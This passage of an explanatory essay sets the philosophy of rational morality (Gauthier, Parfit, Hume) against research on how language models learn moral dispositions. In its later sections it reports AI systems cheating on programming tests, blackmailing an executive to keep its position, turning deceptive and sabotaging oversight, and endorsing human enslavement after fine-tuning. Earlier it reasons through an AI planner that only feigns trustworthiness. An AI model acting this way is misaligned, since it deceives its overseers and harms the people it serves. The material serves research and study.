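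Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story the mathematician Albert Tucker used to explain the game to psychologists. In the usual version, each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes an experiment in early 1950 in which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row.

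If the two traders exchanged crates every month, even a selfish cheesemaker would have a reason to send hers, since the winemaker might otherwise stop trading. But she would have no such reason to send the last crate, or to keep a promise she could break without anyone noticing.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier defends morality as a rational constraint on pursuing one's own interests. He treats it as a bargain that all rational agents would accept, because everyone gains if everyone accepts the constraint. The hard part is showing that an agent should keep its side of the bargain when it would gain more by cheating.

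He compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser, or plain maximiser for short, always does what it expects will benefit it most. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with agents it believes to be constrained too, and treats everyone else as a plain maximiser would. It therefore won't send its crate to someone it expects to cheat.

Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes Gauthier as weighing two arguments about transparent agents, whose dispositions everyone can see. One is that plain maximising is better because it does at least as well whatever other agents do. Gauthier rejects this because what other agents do depends on whom they think they are dealing with. A constrained winemaker who can see that the cheesemaker is a plain maximiser will keep his wine. She then cannot exploit him and gets 1/3, whereas a constrained cheesemaker would have got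 2/3.

People aren't transparent, but Gauthier thought they were "translucent", so that others can often, though not always, tell what they are like. Whether constraint pays then depends on how often people get this right. Let exploiting someone pay 1, mutual cooperation *c*, no cooperation *n*, and being exploited 0, with *c* larger than *n*. Three more numbers describe the population:

- *r* is the share of agents who are constrained.
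- *p* is the chance that two constrained agents who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a plain maximiser who meets a constrained agent will fool and exploit it.

A constrained agent meets another constrained agent with probability *r*. It then gets *c* with probability *p* and otherwise *n*, which averages *n* + *p*(*c* − *n*). It meets a plain maximiser with probability 1 − *r*, and gets 0 with probability *q* and otherwise *n*, which averages *n* − *qn*. Over all its meetings, it can expect:

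*n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*

A plain maximiser gets *n* from its own kind. From a constrained agent, it gets 1 with probability *q* and otherwise *n*. Over all its meetings, it can expect:

*n* + *rq*(1 − *n*)

Constraint pays when the first total is larger than the second. Cancelling the *n* that appears in both, moving the constrained agent's losses to the other side and dividing by *rq*(*c* − *n*) gives Gauthier's condition:

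*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n*/(*r*(*c* − *n*))

The left side compares how often constrained agents find each other with how often cheats fool them. On the right, the first term compares what a successful cheat gains with what each of two cooperators gains. The second term reflects what constrained agents lose to cheats, and it grows as constrained agents become rarer.

In the traders' case, *n* is 1/3 and *c* is 2/3. If half the population is constrained, the terms on the right are 2 and 1, so *p*/*q* must exceed 3. Suppose constrained agents recognise each other 80% of the time and plain maximisers fool them 20% of the time. Then *p*/*q* is 4, and constrained agents average 0.43 while plain maximisers average 0.40. If the figures are 60% and 30%, *p*/*q* is 2, and constrained agents average 0.38 while plain maximisers average 0.43.

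An honest agent needs much better judgement when there are few others like it:

| Share of constrained agents | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 1% | 101 |

Small gains from cooperation have a similar effect. With half the population constrained, if cooperation were worth 0.4 instead of 2/3, the ratio would have to exceed 15. If nobody could tell anyone apart, constrained agents who trusted everyone would have a *p* and a *q* of 1. The resulting ratio of 1 is never enough, because cheating yields more than cooperating.

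The condition assumes that when two constrained agents fail to recognise each other, neither sends anything. In practice, one might send its crate while the other mistakes it for a cheat and sends nothing. Franssen (1994) adds this possibility to the model in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He also argues that the model describes only a single newcomer choosing how to behave among agents who follow fixed rules.

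This second criticism matters because all rational agents would face the same choice. If they switch to whatever currently works better, *r* won't stay fixed. With *p*/*q* at 4, constraint works better when more than a third of agents are constrained, so it would spread above that share and die out below it. Gauthier's argument therefore gives a planner surrounded by cheats no reason to be the first to reform.

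### Guilt and anger

The American economist Robert Frank argued that most people become trustworthy through their emotions rather than by working out a ratio. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason* that guilt can stop someone from cheating when calculation favours it, and anger can make people punish a cheat even when they lose more by punishing than they recover.

Suppose someone steals your bicycle, which is worth 100 pounds, and getting it back would cost you 150 pounds in fees and lost work. If you only calculate what is worth the money, you will let it go, and a thief who knows this has nothing to fear. But if you are known for your temper, the thief may choose another bicycle, and you never have to pay the 150 pounds. Frank concluded, according to The New York Review of Books, that calculating, selfish creatures would chronically do worse than impulsive and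 emotional people.

Frank's *Passions Within Reason* opens with a case where anger turned out badly. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes how some of the Hatfields massacred some of the McCoys, an unnecessary act of revenge that led the McCoys to retaliate. Frank claims only that being prone to anger can benefit a person overall, not that anger helps every time.

*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory amounts to a version of Gauthier's and has the same problems. But guilt avoids one of them. Suppose that cheating would make the cheesemaker feel guilty, and that this would be as bad for her as losing 0.5. Exploiting the winemaker is then worth 0.5 to her, less than the 2/3 she gets by sending the cheese. So she can calculate what is best for her in this case and still keep her promise. Guilt still doesn't help her get the wine unless the winemaker can tell that she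 is the kind of person who feels guilty.

A planner that feels nothing could give itself a substitute for guilt. For example, it could make keeping its agreements a final goal, which would lower the value it assigns to cheating by 0.5.

### When it is rational to be irrational

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a more extreme example of an agent that gains by reasoning less well. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe. If the man opens it, the robber will probably kill them all anyway, so that they can't describe his car to the police. If the man refuses, the robber will probably shoot a child to show that he is serious.

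The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time, and he drinks it. He tells the robber that he loves his children and so begs him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he complains of the agony and asks for more. Neither threats nor pain can now make him open the safe. He also no longer seems likely to note down the robber's number plate, so the robber's best option is to leave.

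Parfit named the case after Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* gives the man the idea. It is clearly rational for the man to take the drug, even though he then acts irrationally under its influence. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

Gauthier needs a stronger conclusion. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines Gauthier's argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards agents who share it, because having it pays. Second, once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit largely grants the first step if agents can't deceive one another, but denies that the second follows. The philosopher David Lewis took a similar view of nuclear deterrence. He agreed that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, since the intention might prevent an attack, but denied that it would be rational to retaliate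 if the attack came.

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit changes the robbery so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man's crazy behaviour is now useless, because the robber is already convinced. But the man still burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. He does this from a disposition that is worth having at the time, so Gauthier has to call the burning rational, which is hard to believe.

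In Parfit's other example, two people on a desert island can each see the other's dispositions. One keeps the other as a slave by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both, and he always carries out his threats. The slave manages to make himself ignore all threats, whatever the consequences. Since threatening him is now pointless, he goes free. One day his former master forgets that threats no longer work on him and threatens to set off the bomb unless the freed man hands over a coconut. The freed man ignores the threat, and they both die.

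Gauthier at first accepted that refusing to hand over the coconut was rational. He later said that an agent need not keep a disposition that turns out to have made its life worse. In reply, Parfit supposed that the man's disposition to ignore threats had once saved his life, and that a rescue party had just landed on the beach. The disposition has made his life better on the whole, so even on Gauthier's revised view he should keep his coconut, although he will die just before the rescuers can reach him.

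Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while it is still worth having. That gives the right answer in Parfit's coconut example, but it also removes Gauthier's reason for keeping promises that could be broken secretly. Being trustworthy helps the cheesemaker while she is negotiating. Once the wine is on its way, she would do better to lose the disposition for just long enough to keep her cheese, provided she can do so secretly.

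Gauthier also argued that an agent would be better off believing his theory of rationality than believing that it should always do what benefits it most. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful without being true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality. If the demon rewarded the belief that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, the belief would be useful but still false.

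Parfit seems to be right about which acts are rational. By 2013, Gauthier himself had stopped describing cooperation as constrained maximisation. But a planner that has changed itself will keep its promises whether or not keeping them is rational. Parfit's objection matters more in practice if the planner can change back. It would then have a good reason to do so as soon as the wine arrived, and a winemaker who understood this would never send any. To benefit from being trustworthy, the planner has to make the change hard to undo and let others see that it is hard to undo.

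### The sensible knave

A planner might do better still by being honest only when a lie could be caught. In *Conclusion*, the last section of his *Enquiry*, Hume calls such a person a "sensible knave". The knave agrees that honesty is generally the best policy and that society needs people to respect property. But he thinks the wisest person generally follows the rule and "takes advantage of all the exceptions".

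Successful knaves raise *q* in Gauthier's condition. Gauthier replied that a constrained agent's disposition prevents her from taking advantage of the exceptions, and that she rightly judges doing so irrational. This explains why someone who is already constrained doesn't cheat, but the knave asks why he should become constrained when he would rather look constrained and be free to cheat.

Gauthier originally answered that people are too translucent to manage this. Parfit reports that Gauthier later gave up the claim that we can't deceive others. He suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would outweigh what one loses by keeping promises one could have broken. Parfit reasonably asks what those benefits are for someone who can promise insincerely and get away with it.

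Hume admitted that it would be hard to convince a man who thought the knave's reasoning needed an answer. If his heart doesn't rebel against treachery, he has lost an important motive to be good, and we can expect him to behave accordingly. Hume addressed his other remarks to people who do feel this revulsion. They enjoy peace of mind and can look back on their conduct with satisfaction. They also see knaves who planned to cheat only in moderation give in to a great temptation and lose their reputations. Even a knave who is never caught has given up his good opinion of himself for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

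None of this would deter a planner that feels nothing. It has no peace of mind to lose, and if it plans well, it won't give in to temptation and steal too much. Human knaves often fail because they are greedy or careless, but this planner could wait until cheating is safe.

Hume also asks what disposition a man would choose if he could remodel his own. He thinks the man would choose benevolence, because it is pleasant to feel no matter what happens, and because other people wish kind people well but envy the rich and ambitious. This may be good advice for human beings, but a planner could get the goodwill just by seeming kind.

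### Those with nothing to offer

Gauthier's agents constrain themselves because they expect to gain from other agents who do the same. They have nothing to gain from an agreement with someone too weak to help or harm them. In the condition, *c* is then no larger than *n*, so constraint gives them no advantage, however well they can tell who else will constrain themselves.

Gauthier does restrict how his agents may treat others before any bargain. Lehning (1990), in *Right Constraints?*, explains that the restriction forbids worsening other people's situation, except where this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. It doesn't require improving their situation. So the bystander may not push the stranger into the river, but may walk on if the stranger is already drowning.

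Self-interested agents might still agree to rescue one another. Anyone who could fall into a river would gain from such an agreement, since a good chance of being saved is worth getting wet for. This gives the stranger some protection, but only if the stranger could return the favour and the potential rescuer might need rescuing too, so a planner that can't drown has no reason to join.

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He thought humane feeling would require us to treat them gently, but that we would not, strictly speaking, owe them justice. A planner that lacks this feeling and reasons only about bargains has no reason to treat them gently.

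An agent that chooses its dispositions for their benefits may even have a reason to terrorise others. If agents can see each other's dispositions, an agent can benefit from becoming someone who always carries out threats, whatever the consequences. Parfit points out that such agents could enslave others by threatening to destroy everyone. If this disposition would benefit the agent as much as trustworthiness would, the agent has just as much reason to acquire it.

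This makes it hard to describe what Gauthier's argument supports as morality. It supports a policy of keeping agreements with useful partners. An agent that follows this policy behaves well towards those who can repay it, and its commitment does move it to act, but its judgements wrongly depend on how useful the other person is. If the winemaker became too ill ever to trade again, a decent cheesemaker would be no more willing to cheat him, but someone choosing a disposition for profit would see no reason to choose one that protected him.

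The agent may still acquire more than that policy. To convince others, the cheesemaker might have to start wanting to keep her word for its own sake rather than for the wine. People can't easily limit such a change. Someone who learns to feel guilty about cheating customers will probably feel guilty about cheating an invalid too. A planner that could write its own goals would have no reason to extend its honesty that far, and would choose the narrowest goal that satisfied its trading partners.

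## What moral dispositions does a system learn from human writing?

A language model gets its dispositions from training, which is mostly predicting what people have written. It doesn't choose them, unlike a planner that can write its own goals.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers make a language model in two main stages. The first, pretraining, uses an enormous collection of mostly human-written text, such as novels, news, forum posts and conversations. The developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a training program then repeats three steps:

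1. It gives the model a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next.
2. It compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next.
3. It slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right token would have had a higher probability.

Suppose a language model has to predict the next word after "He walked past the drowning child and went home. When his wife found out, she was". A good model will give "horrified" a higher probability than "delighted". Nobody has told the model that it is wrong to leave a child to drown, but it predicts better if it has some way of tracking how people judge such things.

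A model will probably also predict people's words better if it represents their emotional states. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that a frustrated customer words a reply differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one. The researchers found representations of emotional states in Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic.

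In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model to respond as one character, usually a helpful assistant. They may give it example conversations to imitate, show it pairs of answers with the better one marked, or reward it for answers that score well. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character in a novel and the model to the novelist. Developers can't specify what this character should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining.

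Language models train mostly on general human writing before they get focused training in logic. This is roughly the reverse of how people sometimes imagine artificial intelligence, as a pure reasoner that might pick up human attitudes later. For example, in *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 550 billion tokens, nearly all of them general text, and then post-trained them on about 4 billion tokens, which included some 160,000 logic puzzles. The web contains proofs and arithmetic too, but models learn from them alongside quarrels, jokes and apologies, so they are not pure reasoners at any stage.

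### What examples can teach

Human writing is full of moral rules, but it rarely states exactly what they cover. In *Rational rules*, Shaun Nichols (2021) argues that ordinary statistical reasoning can explain much of what people learn about a rule's scope. He had earlier argued that strong feelings turn conventions into moral rules.

His main tool is the "size principle", which May (2023) illustrates with dice in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*. A friend has several dice, with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every result is below 6. Any of the dice could have produced these results, but the six-sided die is the most likely. Each number rolled had a 1/6 chance on that die and a 1/10 chance on the ten-sided one, so the 12 rolls favour the six-sided die by (10/6)^12, or about 460 to 1.

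The same reasoning applies to rules. Suppose a learner is considering two versions of a rule about behaviour near rivers. The narrow version forbids four actions, such as pushing someone in or cutting a swimmer's rope. The wide version forbids those four actions and also forbids allowing four things to happen, such as a stranger drowning. The learner then hears about three violations, all of them things somebody did.

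If the examples come at random from the cases that the rule forbids, each one had a probability of 1/4 under the narrow version and 1/8 under the wide version. For three examples, the ratio is:

(1/4)³ ÷ (1/8)³ = 2³ = 8

The examples favour the narrow rule 8 to 1. Even a learner that first thought the wide rule four times as likely would now think the narrow one twice as likely. But one example in which letting a stranger drown breaks the rule would eliminate the narrow version.

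People seem to learn rules in a similar way. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues use the size principle to explain moral distinctions that other researchers attribute to emotion or an innate moral grammar. *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about this research, describes experiments in which people learned a rule from examples of someone's action causing an outcome. They applied it to other actions, but not to failures to prevent an outcome. The rules people already know also matter. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, people who had learned three rules based on consequences tended to expect a new rule to be based on consequences too.

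None of these inferences requires the learner to feel anything, so the deducer could make them if it had suitable premises about probability. But they are reliable only if the examples are a fair sample. Adults may tell children off mostly for actions rather than omissions, because actions are easier to notice. May observes that people often wrong one another through omissions, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and forgotten birthdays. A learner that rarely heard about omissions could reason correctly and still conclude that it is allowed to leave the stranger in the river.

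The size principle can also lead a learner to parochial rules. If every theft that people condemn has a victim from the thief's own community, the learner should infer that the rule protects only members of that community. Nichols accepts this and adds that the learner should adopt a wider rule if it gets evidence for one.

Learners can also use disagreement as evidence that a claim is true only relative to something. A child in Australia learns that July is a winter month, then sees films in which July is in summer, and works out that the season depends on where you are. Nichols thinks people treat "stealing is wrong" as true everywhere because there is broad consensus about it, and "don't marry your cousin" as true only relative to some standards because people disagree about it. This inference works well for the seasons, but people once disagreed about slavery, and few would now say only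 that each side was right by its own standards.

May's main reservation is that the learner's evidence is mostly what parents or society count as a violation, which may be a poor guide to ethics. He contrasts this kind of learning with the rapid change in Americans' attitudes to gay people, which occurred across many age groups and religious denominations. Many people already loved and respected a daughter or friend who then came out, and they could not reconcile that love and respect with condemning other gay people. They resolved the inconsistency, as a rationalist would hope, but it arose only because they loved someone who was gay.

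### From learning a rule to following it

Nichols addresses whether it is rational to be moral in a separate chapter at the end of his book. The deducer could learn the rules of promising, or every rule in a library's books, without concluding that it ought to follow them.

Unlike the deducer's conclusions, a language model's predictions also determine its behaviour. When a model predicts that a decent assistant would offer help, it writes the offer, whereas the deducer only gains a belief about what a decent person would do. If the model is connected to other software, its output can also send an email or run a program.

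So a model can follow a rule without having been given a reason to, because training has caused it to produce text in which the assistant follows that rule. This avoids the deducer's problem but doesn't solve it, since explaining why the assistant ought to help would still require a moral premise. The model's conduct also depends on which character it is predicting, which could be one of the many villains in human writing.

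### What models read about machines

Some of those villains are machines. The web contains science fiction about murderous computers and technical research on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Tice and colleagues tested whether reading about AI affects how a model behaves when it is told that it is an AI. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters each and varied only the text about AI:

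- The first model read ordinary web text.
- The second read the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. A list of blocked terms had flagged about 9% of the data.
- The third read ordinary web text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly when the stakes were high.
- The fourth read ordinary web text plus a similar quantity of documents in which AI systems behaved well.

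They then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what the developers intended. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it share the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Tice and colleagues measured how often each model chose the misaligned action, averaging over eight ways of presenting each question.

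| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices after pretraining | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 21% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 9% |

These figures cover the 2,671 questions that had matching documents. On the other 1,503 questions, which had none, adding good behaviour reduced misaligned choices after pretraining from 40% to 6%, so the model had not just memorised the answers.

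All four models had the same post-training, on about two million example conversations and then about 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The figures in the last column are for models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that instruction, the rates were 35% for ordinary web text and 13% for added good behaviour. Post-training therefore reduced the effect of the added documents but did not remove it.

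A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the first model's 45% suggests that ordinary web text left it with little preference either way rather than making it hostile. The comparison with the second model is the best evidence about human writing, since machines wrote the added documents.

Oddly, the third model ended up behaving better than the first. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. When they added the same kind of documents only at the end of pretraining, the model chose misaligned actions over 73% of the time, and still did so 43% of the time after post-training.

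Stories about good machines helped much less. Tice and colleagues tried adding classic novels rewritten to include a virtuous AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. The more successful documents described situations much like those in the test, which may partly explain the fall to 9%. Those documents also had little effect on a broader set of personality traits. The models were small, and their post-training did not reward them for solving problems with checkable answers. The test also measures whether an AI does what its developers intend, which is morally good only if those intentions are good.

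### From insecure code to villainy

A small amount of later training can also change which character a model produces. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the finished model (trained it further) on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as it had been trained to. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect "emergent misalignment". In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a different model on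 risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to about 41%.

Someone could write insecure code and oppose enslaving humanity without any logical contradiction. But people expect someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program to be bad in other ways too, and they write such characters that way.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found evidence for an explanation along these lines in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

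Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks up a model's internal activity into many patterns, or "features", that researchers can try to interpret. One feature was active in every misaligned model they examined. They called it the "toxic persona" feature because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment.

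They suggest that a model may learn many characters in pretraining, including some bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen the characters who would give such advice, along with their other vices. Some models that Wang and colleagues trained to reason before answering mentioned such characters in their reasoning, including a "bad boy persona".

The change was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of training on correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. This is reassuring for developers, but it also suggests that a model's good conduct may be less stable than a decent person's, since someone paid to write bad code for a week doesn't usually start recommending crimes.

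If fine-tuning mainly brings out characters a model already has, the model's state before fine-tuning should help predict the result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the human writing behind these characters. They identified features that could cause misalignment in four publicly available models. Strengthening one such feature made Google's Gemma 3 give misaligned answers 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated such features most strongly. Many were about villainous characters, domination or abuse, and others were sarcastic blog and opinion posts on various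 subjects.

However, fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned. In the best attempt, 4.6% of the model's answers were misaligned and about a third were incoherent. Another language model then turned the same kind of material into questions and answers. After fine-tuning on those, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, with fewer incoherent answers. The rate was only 4.0% after fine-tuning on questions and answers based on randomly chosen documents.

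Both the content and the form of the training text therefore seem to matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning may attach a character the model learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, rather than teach it a new one. The evidence is indirect, because the makers of the four models haven't published their pretraining data, and a document that strongly activates a feature may not resemble the documents the model learned it from.

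Learning about well-behaved machines doesn't seem to prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested whether their approach would protect models against it and found that it did not.

### Cruelty, prejudice and disagreement

A model can learn prejudice from human writing, as well as villainy. One feature that Vetter and colleagues found in Gemma 2, an earlier Google model, made it state moral rules about how men and women should behave. A model could also learn prejudice without imitating bigots if it applied the size principle to writing in which people condemn only wrongs done to their own group.

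Human-written text is not necessarily a safe choice for later training either. Wang and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. It sometimes recommended suicide to users without being asked, and fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data made this worse.

If developers removed everything cruel from the pretraining data, the model might be bad at recognising cruelty. Tice and colleagues cite research in which models trained on some toxic text ended up safer. In their own experiment, removing most discussion of AI helped much less than adding examples of good behaviour. Many of those examples described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it.

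Disagreement is harder to deal with because developers can't filter it out as they could a flaw. People who write about ethics include utilitarians, Kantians and many others with no theory, and a model that predicts their writing well must be able to continue any of their arguments. Pretraining therefore gives a model many moral outlooks. When developers choose which answers to reward in post-training, they favour some of these outlooks, whether or not they mean to.

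### Rewards for correct answers

Developers increasingly train models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. A program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The reward doesn't depend on how anyone feels about the answer, so this training might make a model more like a planner.

Some evidence comes from economic games played by "reasoning models", which developers train, often by this method, to work through a problem before answering. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared them with ordinary models in six games about cooperation and punishment. Groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less over repeated rounds.

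*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used public goods games, which are like the cheesemaker's dilemma with more traders. Players can pay into a shared fund that benefits everyone or keep their money. Reasoning models often became free-riders. Models that grew more cooperative were 63 percentage points more likely than defecting models to give arguments for cooperating. The paper concludes that reliable cooperation seems to depend less on general reasoning ability than on a concern for the group, as Hume would probably have expected.

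The evidence from moral dilemmas is more mixed. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) paired six reasoning models with similar ordinary ones and found that the reasoning models appealed more often to consequences. With only six pairs, the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). The ordinary models were also told to give their reasons before deciding, while the reasoning models were asked only for a decision.

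*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) disputes an earlier finding that reasoning makes OpenAI's models more utilitarian. The reasoning models tested always agreed to divert a runaway trolley to save more people. But GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, also agreed every time when given the original wording, and GPT-4o agreed almost every time when given two other wordings. The paper concludes that reasoning made the answers more decisive rather than more utilitarian.

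These comparisons can't isolate the effect of rewards, because reasoning models also write more before they answer and may differ in other parts of their training. Wang and colleagues tested rewards more directly and found that a reasoning model rewarded for inaccurate advice became broadly misaligned. Models that learned to cheat on programming problems did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight. Vetter and colleagues cite later research in which even seemingly harmless rewards led to emergent misalignment. So rewards can affect behavior well outside the rewarded task, but their effect is less clear when a model earns them only by solving problems honestly.

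Rewards also cause problems when the task is moral. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) discusses an artificial agent whose duties include rescuing people from water. If its designers simply rewarded it for each rescue, it would probably learn to push people in so it could pull them out. It would plan efficiently, but its goal would only look like concern for the people it rescued.

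The paper suggests learning the reward from a human judge's feedback instead. The judge could object to pushing people in, even if the designers had never thought to forbid it. An agent trained this way would again depend on human moral judgement, and would probably learn the judge's mistakes too.

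## Do language models judge by principle or by something like feeling?

Human writing about right and wrong contains both principles and feelings, so a language model could have learned to make moral judgements in several ways. It might apply rules, such as "help people when it takes little effort". It might have internal states that affect its answers roughly as guilt and indignation affect ours. Or it might rely on neither consistently, and just write what usually comes next in that kind of conversation.

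Researchers with full access to a language model can record its internal activity, change part of it and ask the same question again, whereas psychologists have to infer most of what goes on in someone's head.

### 171 emotions in Claude

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and then followed four steps:

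1. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word (12 on each of 100 topics), in which a character feels that emotion.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers.
3. For each emotion, they averaged the activity across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.
4. They removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral text.

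This left one pattern per emotion, which they call an "emotion vector". They could measure how active a vector was on any text, and strengthen or weaken it by adding it to the model's activity or subtracting it.

The vectors respond to what a text means, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user says they feel great because they took some Tylenol and all their pain is gone. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as cheerful. Hume described a similar reaction in himself to assistants preparing for an operation.

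To test whether the vectors affect the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose one activity from every pair. They turned its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. The more active the "blissful" vector was on an activity, the higher the activity tended to score (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74.

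They then strengthened one vector at a time while the model read half of the activities, and made no change for the other half. Strengthening "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been evenly split between two activities, it would now choose the one it read with "blissful" strengthened about 77% of the time, or the one it read with "hostile" strengthened about 15% of the time.

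This is good evidence that the vectors cause some of the model's preferences and don't just accompany them. But the experiment measured what the model would prefer to do, not what it judged to be right, and someone can dislike formatting tables without thinking it wrong. It also resembles the experiments in which people judged bribery while feeling disgusted by something else, because the hostility came from the researchers, not the activity. It supports the claim that something like emotion influences the model's choices, but it can't show that moral judgement consists of such states.

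The vectors affected the model's conduct too. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In a simulated company, the same change made an earlier version of the model more likely to blackmail an executive to avoid losing its position. Strengthening the "calm" vector reduced both cheating and blackmail.

Unpleasant emotions didn't always make the model behave worse. Strengthening "happy" or "sad" made it less likely to blackmail. Weakening "nervous" made it more likely to blackmail and left it expressing few moral reservations, as though some of its scruples had depended on being nervous. Strengthening "loving" made it more likely to go along with users' delusions.

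When researchers strengthened the model's desperation vector and this led it to cheat, its written reasoning sometimes read like calm technical problem-solving. Hume claimed that people mistake calm passions for reason, which was hard to check by introspection. Here the researchers knew that an emotion vector was affecting the outcome because they had strengthened it themselves. So a model's calm tone is poor evidence that it is reasoning from principle.

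The closest thing to moral indignation appeared when a user asked for help getting young people on low incomes to spend more on a game with gambling-like features. The "angry" vector was active while the model listed the harms this would do, and less active once it had refused. But the model might have refused because of a rule, and the vector's activity might have accompanied the refusal without causing it. To find out, someone would have to weaken the vector and see whether the model still refused.

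Sofroniew and colleagues also compared Claude before and after post-training. Both versions mostly preferred the same activities, but the post-trained one liked harmful and unsafe ones less. The emotion vectors seem to come largely from pretraining, so having them wasn't enough to give the model its full aversion to wrongdoing. Post-training may have added rules, or it may have changed when the vectors become active. It did make the "brooding" and "gloomy" vectors more active and the "playful" vector less active.

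### Whose emotions are they?

Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", meaning that an internal representation of an emotion makes it behave as a person with that emotion might. They don't claim that it feels anything.

The researchers also didn't find a lasting emotional state. The vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. If Claude is writing a story about a grieving widow, they track her grief, and may go back to tracking the assistant's reactions when the story ends. The researchers looked for a more persistent signal by training a classifier on conversations in which a character hid an emotion or talked about something else. When the character was hiding an emotion, the classifier picked the right one out of 15 about three-quarters of the time. But on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little discernible emotion,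 so they didn't trust it. They suggest that any lasting state may take a form their method can't detect, or that the model retrieves a character's emotion from the earlier text whenever it's relevant.

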